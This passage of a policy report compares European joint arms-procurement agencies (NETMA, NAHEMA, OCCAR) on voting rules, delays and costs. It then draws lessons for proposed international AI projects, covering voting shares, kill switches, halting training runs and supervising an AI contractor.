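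The fixed price therefore protected the states from most of the extra cost, though not from the delay. Deliveries to France, planned for October 2009 to May 2019, were rescheduled for 2013 to 2024, and new technical problems then delayed them further. The engine took longer to develop than planned, its gearbox proved fragile, and its control software was difficult to get right. Governments had pressed Airbus to choose that engine, so they share some of the responsibility for these engineering faults.

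The French auditors make a more limited criticism of OCCAR's rules, which is that they slowed decisions. The participating states had delegated so little that OCCAR had to consult them on contract changes affecting cost, timetable or technical requirements, which led to what the auditors regarded as excessive discussion among the partners. Every signatory also had to agree to contract amendments, so there could be further delay even after Airbus had found a technical solution. The auditors do not say how many months this added.

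They also observed that OCCAR's states could decide some major non-financial matters by qualified majority but rarely did, because they did not want to strain relations. This supports the suspicion that OCCAR's members have an unwritten rule against outvoting each other. OCCAR's weighted voting may therefore differ less from NAHEMA's unanimity in practice than it does under the written rules.

OCCAR's A400M contract let the customer states withhold part of the payment for aircraft that lacked the promised military functions and charge penalties for delay. Together, these could reach a quarter of an aircraft's price. The contract defined five levels of military capability, and by 2017 the A400M had not reached even the first. Early that year, Airbus's chief executive complained that the withheld payments and penalties were causing cash problems.

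France urgently needed aircraft for its military operation in the Sahel, so it agreed with Airbus on a reduced standard, called Hexagone, that was not in the contract. By early 2017 it had six Hexagone aircraft, which performed well, according to the auditors. France kept its claim to the full capability, but Airbus now knew that it could meet a large customer's most urgent needs with less than the contract required.

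### Boxer and the Aster missile

The Dutch government called the decision to have OCCAR manage the Boxer a good one. Its final evaluation of the first 200 vehicles, which parliament received in 2024, found that they met the requirements well. The project kept to its budget but took a few years longer than planned. The government gave parliament no specific causes for the delay and said the delay had done no clear harm.

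The supplier paid to repair the Boxer's defects, which is good evidence that OCCAR enforced the contract. The government did not describe the defects or say what the repairs cost, but the supplier could presumably afford them. Airbus lost so much on the A400M that the states agreed to new terms, while the Boxer's supplier apparently had no comparable reason to ask for them.

It is unclear whether the delay came from the supplier, changed requirements or slow decisions by OCCAR or the two governments. The Dutch government gave this favourable account while asking parliament to approve membership of OCCAR. But it did admit the delay, and the evaluation itself predates the bill.

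The Dutch memorandum to the Tweede Kamer adds that the project was technically complex, because one basic vehicle had to carry several kinds of modules, and that it benefited from OCCAR's technical and organisational knowledge. The Netherlands ordered five versions, including an ambulance and a command post. The NH90 also had many versions, but the Boxer's module can be changed while the vehicle underneath stays the same, which made it easier for the two countries to get what they wanted without redesigning the whole vehicle.

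The Cour des comptes is most positive about the Aster anti-aircraft missiles, which OCCAR manages for France and Italy under the FSAF programme. The two countries agreed on common specifications, and an integrated European company, MBDA, could organise development and production efficiently. The auditors estimate that each missile cost about 10 per cent less to produce than it would have in a smaller national production run. This estimate compares Aster with a hypothetical French missile, so it does not show whether the programme kept to its original budget or timetable.

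The auditors credited this success to the common requirements, the integrated company and the missile being less complex than the other weapons they had studied, rather than to OCCAR in particular. The A400M also had common requirements and a single manufacturer, so the clearest difference is that the missile was easier to build.

The same missile is part of PAAMS, a naval air defence system that France and Italy developed with Britain. In 2001 the National Audit Office attributed 19 months of delay to the weakness of the prime contractor, a three-nation joint venture that companies had formed solely for this project. OCCAR did not yet have the legal power to place contracts, so it can hardly have caused that delay.

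French auditors also found that OCCAR's states had not put global balance into practice. Governments still demanded work in return for their money on each programme, which led to extra production sites for the Tiger attack helicopter and for FREMM, a class of French and Italian frigates. The Tiger had four assembly lines for only 185 helicopters, or about 46 per line. The auditors thought the extra sites often raised the final price and made exports harder.

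France and Germany had agreed on strict parity for the Tiger long before OCCAR took over the programme. OCCAR cannot offer the same explanation for FREMM, because France and Italy ordered the frigates after its treaty had come into force. Each country's shipyards built most of its own ships, and the auditors describe the result as two national programmes side by side. OCCAR had a rule that should have prevented this, but its members preferred to keep the work at home.

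### Smaller orders and late approvals

Governments under all three agencies bought less than they had planned. The British figures in the table are from the 2011 audit and the French ones from 2018.

| Programme | Agency | Country | Planned order | Later order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | NETMA | Britain | 232 | 160 | 31% |
| NH90 | NAHEMA | France | 160 | 101 | 37% |
| Tiger | OCCAR | France | 215 | 71 | 67% |
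| FREMM frigate | OCCAR | France | 17 | 8 | 53% |
| A400M | OCCAR | France | 50 | 50 | None |

A smaller order raises the cost of each weapon and can also force the states to renegotiate the contract. In 1993, Germany reduced its order for COBRA, a radar that locates enemy artillery, from 28 systems to five. The companies' maximum price no longer applied, and the production cost of each system rose by 25 per cent, which none of the partners could afford. Bringing the cost down and obtaining new national approvals took 42 months. OCCAR did not take on the programme until 1999.

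France kept its order for the A400M but spread deliveries over more years to reduce annual spending. Its military spending plans for 2009–14 and 2014–19 delayed the NH90 in the same way. The Cour des comptes regards such changes as the main difficulty in joint programmes, and notes that most of these changes also affect national programmes. It found that cooperation gives a programme's budget no special protection. Governments that rely on partners to protect a programme from cuts will probably see it survive in a smaller form.

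In a 2001 survey, the National Audit Office found that Britain's 36 joint procurement programmes were running 28 months late on average. The auditors attributed 11 of those months to cooperation. The other 17 had causes that could also have delayed a national programme.

Cooperation caused about 400 months of delay across all 36 programmes. The largest single cause was the way the companies organised themselves, which added 78 months in six programmes. Partners' budget problems and slow decisions on whether to continue together added 110 months in seven programmes. The auditors counted joint management as a separate cause, so it must have added fewer than 78 months, or at most about a fifth of the total.

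That fifth probably understates the effect of the agencies' rules. Of the 44 programmes for which the auditors had reliable information, 34 required unanimous decisions. If one parliament was late, the survey recorded the delay as a late national approval, although the unanimity rule made the other states wait. But if the decision needed every state's money, they would have had to wait under any rule.

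The survey attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion overrun in joint development programmes to cooperation. The auditors' text gives this share as 2 per cent, but it is 11 per cent. About £100 million of the £145 million came from changes to Eurofighter after Germany objected to the price.

The share is low partly because officials had included the expected extra cost of cooperation in their original estimates. They had estimated that developing Eurofighter jointly would cost 196 per cent of what developing a comparable British aircraft would. Britain was to pay a third of that, or about 65 per cent of the cost of going alone. Cooperation could therefore nearly double the total development cost without causing an overrun, and still save Britain money. Audits that compare results with the approved budget leave out this part of the cost.

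### What the agencies cost to run

NETMA and OCCAR both cost little to run compared with the money they handle. The OCCAR figures come from the Cour des comptes, and the NETMA figures come from the agency's own accounts.

| | NETMA, 2024 | OCCAR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | €54.2 million | €46.1 million |
| Programme spending | About €6 billion | €3.7 billion |
| Running costs as a share of spending | 0.9% | 1.2% |
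| Staff | 253 posts | 235 people |
| Spending per post or employee | €24 million | €16 million |

The gap between 0.9 and 1.2 per cent is no reason to prefer NETMA, because the figures are eight years apart and the agencies do different work. NETMA manages two aircraft and deals with a few large suppliers, while OCCAR had 13 programmes in 2016, each with its own group of states and its own contracts. Paying a €100 million bill takes little more work than paying a €1 million one, so an agency with large bills will look efficient.

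The ratio of an agency's running costs to the spending it manages can improve when a programme goes wrong. Suppose an agency costs €50 million a year and manages €5 billion of spending, a ratio of 1 per cent. If the companies then charge 25 per cent more for the same work, spending rises to €6.25 billion and the ratio falls to 0.8 per cent.

National project offices add to these costs. Britain's own Eurofighter team cost £15.2 million in 2009–10, which the defence ministry had not included in its £37 billion forecast of the aircraft's whole-life cost. If the other three governments had each spent as much, the four teams would have cost about £61 million, more than NETMA costs to run today. The other teams may well have been smaller, since Britain was the largest customer.

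A better test of an agency is whether national teams shrink after it takes over a programme. Britain cut its own staff on the COBRA radar by more than half when the programme moved to OCCAR. The Dutch government says OCCAR's management of the Boxer also reduced the workload in both countries without adding bureaucracy, but it gave the lower house of parliament no staff numbers.

A low ratio of running costs to programme spending can also mean that the agency has too few people to check what the companies charge. NETMA's staff costs come to about €174,000 per post, so 20 more engineers would cost about €3.5 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the agency's €6 billion of programme spending by 0.06 per cent. The ratio would still rise slightly, so a board that judged the agency by it would have a reason not to hire them.

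## Can the results be traced to agency design?

Eurofighter under NETMA and the A400M under OCCAR were both years late. The delays can't be attributed to either agency's rules without knowing how the same aircraft would have fared under different rules, which no one can observe. Researchers compare different programmes instead. Most have compared joint programmes with national ones or asked why governments created particular agencies, so their work provides only indirect evidence on whether one agency's design is better than another's.

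### Joint programmes compared with national ones

Heuninckx reviewed the research in the 2008 primer and concluded that, once development has begun, joint programmes' delays are only slightly longer than those of similar national ones, if at all, and their cost overruns are much the same. Both depended more on the weapon's complexity than on whether states built it together. If cooperation as a whole makes so little difference, the way governments organise it probably explains little of the delay after development begins, unless good agencies offset bad ones in the average.

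Some of this evidence comes from a 1981 study of aerospace programmes by RAND, an American research institute, and some describes British programmes as they stood at the end of 2006. Eurofighter's cost was commercially sensitive, so Heuninckx had to estimate it. These comparisons also leave out the period before launch, when governments negotiate requirements, money and work shares, and when cooperation probably causes most of its delay. The National Audit Office's 2001 survey suggests a larger effect, averaging 11 months per programme, but that figure depends on someone's judgement of what caused each delay.

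Cooperation has a clearer effect on the cost of development. According to a rule that Heuninckx takes from another RAND study, from 1980, developing a weapon jointly costs about as much as developing it nationally, multiplied by the square root of the number of participating states:

joint cost ≈ national cost × √n

Under the square-root rule, if a fighter would cost one country €20 billion to develop, two countries would pay about €28 billion together, or €14 billion each. Four would pay €40 billion together, or €10 billion each. British officials expected Eurofighter's four-nation development to cost 196 per cent of what a national programme would cost, close to the 200 per cent the rule gives.

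The formula distinguishes between joint programmes only by their number of partners. Such a simple rule would presumably fit badly if the choice of agency mattered a great deal. But the formula is based on programmes older than both NETMA and OCCAR, and the RAND study mentions other possible formulas.

### Does the number of partners matter?

Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the common belief that joint programmes become inefficient with more than two partners. They ran a regression on a small sample of programmes and compared Airbus with Boeing. They found no evidence in either that more partners lengthen development, but acknowledged that data problems made the idea hard to test.

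This is surprising, because under unanimity each additional government can delay a decision. Engineers may keep working while governments deliberate, or the extra negotiations may take place before development starts. The comparison with Boeing is also better evidence about companies than about governments. Airbus has factories in several countries, but it sells its airliners to airlines, which do not have to agree with one another on every design change.

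A small sample could also hide a real effect. Suppose each extra partner adds six months to development, and programmes otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 24 months. If a researcher compared ten two-nation programmes with ten four-nation ones, the true difference would be 12 months, but the standard error of the estimated difference would be 24 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 11 months. The comparison would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five. A four-in-five chance would require about 125 programmes in total, but Heuninckx cites an estimate that European states launched only 59 joint programmes between the Second World War and the end of the century.

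A researcher can instead study a few similar programmes closely. In *International armaments collaboration and the limits of reform*, DeVore (2014) examined the five combat aircraft that European states had developed together since the 1950s, to see whether cooperation delivers the benefits its supporters expect. Looking only at combat aircraft reduces differences in technical difficulty. However, the five programmes are spread over six decades and still differ in many other ways, and OCCAR has never managed a fighter, so comparing them cannot show whether OCCAR would have done better than a NATO agency.

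### Explanations that have nothing to do with the agency

The Aster missile and the A400M turned out very differently under the same OCCAR treaty, most obviously because the missile was easier to build.

Results also depend on which companies take part. Heuninckx reports that the most successful joint programmes brought together companies with complementary skills, not competitors, and avoided duplicating work. Governments often choose these companies before an agency gets involved, so the agency may be credited or blamed for suppliers it did not choose.

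The type of contract affects how much of an overrun appears in government accounts, because under a fixed price the company bears much of it as a loss. An audit of only the states' spending therefore makes the A400M look cheaper than it was.

Cuts in orders raise the cost of each weapon under any agency. Britain's cost per Eurofighter rose by about £54 million, while its order fell from 232 aircraft to 160. Spreading the same £6.7 billion of development over the original 232 would have reduced the cost of each aircraft by about £13 million, so the smaller order accounts for roughly a quarter of the rise. Smaller orders also make production less efficient. A study of French defence contracts that Heuninckx cites found that producing 1 per cent more raises total production cost by only 0.86 per cent. By the same relation, halving an order makes each weapon about 10 per cent more expensive to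 build.

### Shared threats and trust

DeVore and Stai (2019) argue in *When Collaboration Works* that joint programmes succeed when the governments face a common threat and belong to the same alliance. A large project can take decades, during which generals or company managers may decide that it no longer suits them. A government needs a strong reason to overrule them, and a shared enemy provides one. Allies also gain more from using the same equipment and have less reason to fear that a partner will cut off supplies.

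The theory fits Germany's attempt to leave Eurofighter in 1992, just after the Cold War. It fits less well with 2026, when France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter although they were allies and both were rearming. It also explains little of the difference between NETMA and OCCAR, because nearly all the states that use either are in NATO. GCAP will be a more useful test, since Japan has no mutual defence treaty with Britain or Italy.

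In *Governing Opportunism in International Armaments Collaboration*, Kapstein focuses on trust. Partners in an international venture may neglect their share of the work, hold up the project to get better terms or try to take each other's technology, and these problems are harder to control across borders than within one country. Trust could affect both an agency's design and its results. Governments that trust each other may give the staff more freedom and may also settle disputes faster. Their programmes would then finish sooner than others even if the staff's freedom made no difference.

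### Why the agencies ended up with different designs and programmes

Governments rarely design an agency from scratch. *Organizing international armaments cooperation* (DeVore, 2012) examines the institutional design of Europe's armaments organisations and their path dependence, or how early choices restrict later ones. NETMA, for example, replaced two older agencies but still serves a separate organisation of states for each aircraft.

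DeVore's *Explaining European armaments cooperation* studied the organisations that existed before the European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU's body for defence cooperation. It predicted that cooperation would remain spread across several organisations and that national governments would remain the main force behind change. The creation of a separate organisation for GCAP supports this prediction, but the European Commission's growing role in funding OCCAR projects fits it less well.

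Companies influenced the agencies' design too. Kurc and Oktay argue that the economic interests of a transnational class of defence firms fundamentally shaped OCCAR and similar bodies. *Producing European armaments* (2014) also identifies growing corporate influence and a declining role for military professionals. If companies that were already merging across borders wanted an agency like OCCAR, its programmes would tend to have better-integrated suppliers regardless of its rules.

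Governments also choose which programmes go to which agency, so the assignment is not random. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that OCCAR's members jointly decided which programmes to bring into it, considering "a variety of factors" (Hansard (2002)). According to Heuninckx, governments have very often chosen the managing organisation ad hoc, sometimes for political reasons.

Defence ministers approved a joint purchasing centre at the European Defence Agency (EDA) in May 2026, but tanks, fighter jets and frigates remain outside its remit, according to the EDA's *Buying military equipment together*. So even if the centre delivers everything on time, this will not show that it could have built Eurofighter faster than NETMA did.

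The invented figures below show how far such selection can mislead. Agency A is two months slower than Agency B on both easy and hard programmes, but governments give Agency A most of the easy ones.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy programmes | 8 | 2 |
| Average delay on easy programmes | 8 months | 6 months |
| Hard programmes | 2 | 8 |
| Average delay on hard programmes | 38 months | 36 months |
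| Average delay on all ten | 14 months | 30 months |

A government that saw only the last row would choose the slower agency. It could avoid this mistake by comparing programmes of similar difficulty. Someone would have to rate the difficulty before the results were known, because people tend to call a programme difficult once it is late.

It is hard to say which agency's results look better because of the programmes it was given. NETMA manages only fighters, which are among the most complex weapons governments buy. OCCAR has simpler programmes, but it inherited several from other bodies, along with their old agreements and problems.

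All these comparisons leave out programmes that never start. Tothova and Clapp (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, report that, according to a 2022 review, EU states spent only 18 per cent of their defence investment jointly, against a benchmark of 35 per cent set in 2007. They attribute the slow progress to political, industrial and governance constraints. If an agency's rules deterred governments from starting joint programmes, the harm would show up in this low share and not in any programme's delays.

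### Why voting rules are especially hard to test

Testing the effect of a voting rule would require similar programmes that took the same kinds of decisions, some by majority and others by unanimity. OCCAR does not provide them, because its weighted voting rule mainly covers the running of the organisation. Heuninckx found in the 2011 thesis that OCCAR's Board and committees took most of their decisions unanimously, and the French audit of 2018 found much the same. Comparing OCCAR with the NATO agencies therefore mostly means comparing organisations that all decide by consensus.

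Ten of the programmes in the National Audit Office's survey did not require unanimity, so comparing their delays with those of the others is a possible starting point. But ten is a very small sample, and these programmes probably differed from the rest in other ways. For example, if one nation led some of them, any advantage could come from having a single customer.

Even complete minutes would not settle whether an agency's design affected its results, because a state that expects to lose a vote may give in before anyone calls one.

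Staff autonomy is nearly as hard to study. When Heuninckx wrote the thesis, OCCAR's Director could approve only "minor contracts", while a committee of the participating states approved the major ones. Each programme drew its own line between minor and major contracts in a decision that OCCAR did not publish. OCCAR had not applied its purchasing rules to many of its most important contracts, because the governments had settled the terms before it signed. Comparing the agencies' rulebooks would therefore reveal little about who made these decisions.

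Heuninckx proposed letting the Director award any contract that fitted within the year's available budget and report to the states afterwards. If some programmes adopted this and others did not, researchers could compare programmes with different degrees of autonomy.

Giving an agency more autonomy does not necessarily improve results. If states keep every decision for themselves, each can protect its own factories and preferred equipment, and all may end up with a worse weapon. Economists call this a collective-action problem. If states delegate widely, they face the principal-agent problem instead, in which the agency may pursue its own interests rather than theirs. DeVore calls the choice between these risks the arms collaboration dilemma. A comparison of a very weak agency with a very strong one could therefore show no difference because both did badly, for opposite reasons.

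### What better evidence would look like

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of every contract change, showing when the agency proposed it, when each state agreed and when the company could start work. Suppose four states approve a change after two, three, five and eleven months. Unanimity takes eleven months, while a rule requiring three of the four states would have allowed the change after five. Researchers could use such records to estimate the delay caused by unanimity without needing a second agency for comparison.

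The estimate would be too high for any change that needed the fourth state's money. The six months also matter only if the companies had no other work in the meantime. Under a different rule, the states might have bargained differently. Perhaps the third state would have taken longer because its vote had become decisive.

Programmes that changed agency would also help show whether agency design affects results, since the weapon and most of the partners stay the same. British auditors continued to criticise Eurofighter after it moved to NETMA, which suggests that a new agency makes little difference if the governments keep the same control over it.

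However, governments may move a programme to a new agency because it is in trouble, and a programme at its worst point is likely to improve under any manager. The COBRA radar, for example, was already 42 months behind schedule when OCCAR took it over.

OCCAR's members began to assign programmes by weighted vote in March 2017. Its records should show how long such proposals took before and after the change. Any improvement might not be due to the voting rule, because new EU money and the war in Ukraine have also changed how quickly European governments act.

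Comparing joint programmes with national ones of similar difficulty could help to separate the agency's effect from the difficulty of the weapon. The Rafale, a fighter of the same generation that France developed alone, is an obvious match for Eurofighter. One such comparison shows the effect of cooperation as a whole, so testing agency design requires at least two, with joint programmes under different agencies. Suppose one agency's programme is 40 months late and its national match 25, while another agency's programme is 30 months late and its match 10. The first agency's programme has the longer delay, but cooperation added 15 months to it and 20 to the second's.

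### How strong the evidence is for each claim

Until someone collects such records, the evidence is stronger for some parts of agency design than for others.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity makes programmes later | Auditors' criticism of NAHEMA and of Eurofighter's management | No similar programmes that used majority voting | Weak |
| Giving staff more freedom would make programmes faster | British and French auditors found slow decisions where states delegated little | No agency with much greater freedom to compare | Moderate for routine decisions, weak for whole programmes |
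| A fixed price moves extra costs to the company | Airbus's losses on the A400M, repairs to the Boxer | The A400M states still agreed to pay more | Strong |
| A single contractor with a fixed price delivers sooner | None that separates the contract from the weapon | The A400M had both and was late | Weak |
| Dividing work by nationality raises costs | Extra assembly lines, such as the Tiger's four | Estimates of the size vary widely | Strong on direction, weak on size |
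| OCCAR's global balance avoids this cost | None that compares the two rules | Governments kept demanding work on each programme | Very weak |

The evidence on staff autonomy gets a slightly better grade than the evidence on the voting rule because auditors in two countries, looking at different agencies, both described officials having to ask governments for decisions they might have made themselves. Delegating such decisions removes the wait under any voting rule. But the auditors did not measure how much sooner a whole programme would have finished with more delegation, and the engineering may have been late anyway.

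The case against national work shares is the strongest on cost, because a second assembly line clearly adds expense, and showing this doesn't require comparing agencies. The size of the effect is less certain. Heuninckx cites estimates that *juste retour* can raise a programme's cost by 33 to 100 per cent. For two to four partners, the square-root rule gives an increase of 41 to 100 per cent in development costs from all causes together. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the first covers whole programmes and the second covers only development. Still, the higher estimates for *juste retour* are probably too high for a typical programme, because they would mean that conflicting requirements and slow decisions added almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

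Even a much smaller effect would matter more than the agencies' running costs. If national work shares raised costs by 10 per cent, removing them would save about €545 million of the roughly €6 billion that passes through NETMA in a year. That is ten times what the agency costs to run. NETMA's staff could not make that saving alone, because the four governments decide how to divide the work.

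## What these agencies suggest for a joint international AI project

Several research groups have proposed that governments develop advanced AI jointly, as some governments already do with fighter aircraft. The record of the armaments agencies is too limited to show which design would work best for such a project. It does show what the founders would have to agree on in advance, and most of the proposals leave much of that undecided.

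### The main proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan, in which a single, highly secure laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban anyone else from training AI models with more than a set amount of computing, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any economically useful task at least as well as people can.

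The research organisation Forethought proposes a joint AI project modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of that network with its allies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea into a draft treaty with nine founding states: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

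Other plans leave the United States out. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada alongside EU countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* makes a similar case, and *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, describes the result as an international laboratory with public and private owners.

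| Proposal | Votes | Who develops the AI | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No rule given | The laboratory's own researchers | Member states, but few people see the research |
| Forethought (2026) | 52% for the United States; two-thirds majority for major decisions | One or more companies under contract | A board of governments; founders hold kill switches |
| CFG | Partly weighted by investment; supermajority for major decisions | In-house teams for sensitive work, partner institutions for the rest | A board of political representatives with two expert boards |
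| Abecassis and colleagues | No rule given | A few core facilities, fewer than the number of states | Member states, with "operational autonomy" for managers |

These four cite CERN, Intelsat, the ITER fusion reactor, the Manhattan Project, the European Space Agency and Airbus, but none takes an armaments agency as its model. Airbus is an odd precedent for a government body because it is a company, and OCCAR's trouble with the A400M was largely about how governments should supervise the company. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage named the lack of a detailed plan as the biggest obstacle to real support for a "CERN for AI".

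Intelsat's voting rule is the most interesting precedent. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from its partners. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch, but the United States could then approve it with those three countries' votes. OCCAR's ten-vote threshold, by contrast, stays the same however long a dispute lasts. According to Forethought, Intelsat's members still took most decisions unanimously, as OCCAR's do.

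The 2026 proposal gives the United States 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries and companies can receive or buy the rest. Shares carry votes, except those held by companies. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model, need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, a condition that Forethought's draft treaty leaves out. If only the founders hold votes at first, the United States has 52 of 67, or 78 per cent, and under the draft treaty it could take even the major decisions alone. A government would want to know before signing whether unsold shares count in the total, because if they did, the United States would need the support of every other founder to reach two-thirds.

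### Which decisions need which rule

Buchanan and Tullock's theory suggests requiring unanimity for decisions that could severely harm one member, and Scharpf's suggests asking what happens if the members fail to agree. A veto does little damage if disagreement leaves things as they are and the members can try again next month.

Releasing a model's weights meets both conditions. The weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Refusing to release them also has drawbacks, but the states can reverse a refusal.

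Admitting a member is similarly hard to undo, because a newcomer keeps any project secrets it has learned. GCAP's treaty requires unanimity for admission. OCCAR's does not, but a new OCCAR member joins only the programmes it chooses to pay for, so existing members risk less.

Rules for military use are harder to set. Every state has reason to want a veto, since without one it could end up having helped pay for an attack it opposed. But a government that believes it is in danger will not wait for six others to agree, and a vote cannot physically stop a state from using computers on its own territory. The members might do better to agree beforehand on uses that need no further consent, such as defending their own networks, and keep the veto for everything else.

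A weighted majority suits frequent decisions that members can undo, such as choosing the Director, dividing computing time among research projects, and setting security rules. It also suits decisions to sell access to a model over the internet, because the agency keeps the model's weights and can switch the service off.

Some decisions cannot wait for a vote. If an intruder is copying the weights, staff must cut the connection within minutes or hours, whereas the Eurofighter states allow themselves 40 working days for a decision and sometimes miss the deadline. Staff must also be able to cancel a colleague's access or stop a training run that is producing dangerous behaviour. CFG's plan partly meets these needs by including a director of security, giving managers full autonomy over daily decisions, and having the agency specify in advance which new AI abilities will trigger tighter controls.

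The power to stop work should be held more widely than the power to restart it, because a halt that comes too late may be useless, while an unnecessary one wastes computing time. CFG estimates that its project would cost €30 to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for datacentres. If the datacentres last four years, leaving all of them idle costs about €17 million a day. A false alarm that stopped work for three days would therefore cost about €51 million, which is a large sum but less than 0.2 per cent of the project's cost.

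### An illustrative AI agency

The following design is an illustration, and no government or research group has proposed it. The members are Britain, France, Germany and Japan, with ten votes each, and Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands, with five each, for a total of 55. A proposal under the weighted rule fails if members holding at least 15 votes oppose it. Each state pays €600 million per vote over three years, so the ten-vote members pay €6 billion each and the five-vote members pay €3 billion each. The agency receives €33 billion in total, which is within CFG's range.

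| Decision | Who must agree | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member, release weights, or approve a new military use | All seven states | Any one state |
| Start a very large training run | Weighted vote | 15 opposing votes |
| Choose the Director or the main contractor, or set security rules | Weighted vote | 15 opposing votes |
| Halt a training run or cut off access | The Director or the head of security, alone | Nobody in advance |
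| Restart within three days of a halt | The Director and the head of security together | Either of them |
| Restart after three days | Weighted vote | 15 opposing votes |

No state has the 15 votes needed to defeat a proposal alone under weighted voting. A larger member can defeat one with any other state. Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands can do so together, but no two of them can. If each state is 95 per cent likely to support a proposal, as assumed earlier, it passes 96 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. On the Banzhaf index, each larger member has 17.6 per cent of the power and each smaller one 9.8 per cent, close to their shares of the votes.

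Suppose a model in training proves unexpectedly good at breaking into computers. The head of security stops the run and tells the seven governments afterwards. Three days later the cause is still unclear, so the decision on whether to restart passes to the board. Germany alone cannot block a restart, but Germany and Canada together have 15 votes, which is enough to keep the run stopped.

Under this rule, France and South Korea could also keep a harmless run stopped until the others agreed to put the next datacentre in France, with South Korean chips. A clause like Intelsat's would reduce that danger. For example, if independent experts had found the run safe, the number of opposing votes needed to keep it stopped could rise from 15 to 25 after 30 days, and France and South Korea would then need another ten votes.

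The votes also don't make members pay. If Britain withheld its €6 billion, the agency would lose 18 per cent of its budget, and no majority could replace the money. Britain's money for GCAP came late despite the programme's treaty, but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* attributes CERN's stable, long-term funding to its treaty. An AI agency would probably need its members to pay for each phase before it began, though getting this through seven parliaments would be harder than writing it into an agreement.

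Adding the United States would upset the balance. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. With 30 votes, it could block any proposal alone under the 15-vote threshold. If the threshold were raised to 31, the United States would need one partner to block a proposal, and at least four of the other members would have to combine to block one without it. But the other members could then outvote the United States, which would be unlikely to accept this when it could build the same AI without them. Forethought would give the United States a majority of the votes, largely for this reason.

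### Where the comparison with weapons holds

Weapons agencies already handle secrets, national companies and partners of unequal size. CERN offers little guidance on dealing with national companies because it does not buy its main product from a national champion. OCCAR's rule that one official serves all the participating states would suit an AI agency, because having two officials for every post would double the number of people with access to secrets. CFG expects a familiar problem, that countries with influence over funding might favour projects that benefit their own industries.

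Dividing the work might even be easier. When countries develop a helicopter together, each wants to build part of it, and a second assembly line adds cost. An AI model needs only one training run, after which every member can use the whole model. States would still compete for datacentres and research jobs. Intelsat had a sensible compromise. It awarded contracts to members' companies in proportion to investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

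### A supplier that knows more than the agency

The agency would probably depend on its supplier more than a weapons programme does. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and they have plenty of customers besides governments. Forethought's plan names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, so the agency could hold a real competition for the first contract, which GCAP could not. But members would have to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. By the second contract, the losing companies would have no recent experience of building such models, and the agency would face a single supplier, as GCAP does with Edgewing.

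A review of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows what supervising such a company is like. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

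An agency that paid for the work could insist on seeing more without having to publish it, so the redactions are a problem mainly for the public and for parliaments. The agency's harder problem is that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it, so a right to inspect the company's records would not have settled the matter.

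The company and its overseer can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a joint project, the contract would have to give the agency the final say on such questions, and the agency would need enough specialists of its own to decide them.

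Fixed prices have the best record of any contract tool in weapons programmes, but they are of little help for a joint AI project because nobody can say in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do. The states would probably have to reimburse the company's costs, so they would depend even more on engineers who could tell whether the company needed all the computing time it charged for.

### A product that members can copy

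Withdrawal penalties probably helped to keep Germany in Eurofighter, but they would do little to restrain a state that could leave an AI project with a copy of the weights. That state would already have the finished product, whereas a state that leaves a fighter programme may take some technical knowledge but still has to build the aircraft. One reader, commenting online on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, thought that a multilateral project could hardly prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable.

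Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and giving each founder only a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This protects a stored copy better than one in use, because a datacentre needs usable weights to run the model, and the host state could try to seize them.

The proposal therefore also gives the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the datacentres. It does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, and each of the nine leaders had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or to gain leverage in a dispute, the project would face about a 9 per cent chance of such a shutdown every year. Requiring several leaders to agree would make misuse less likely but slow down a shutdown in an emergency.

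### A technology that outruns its board

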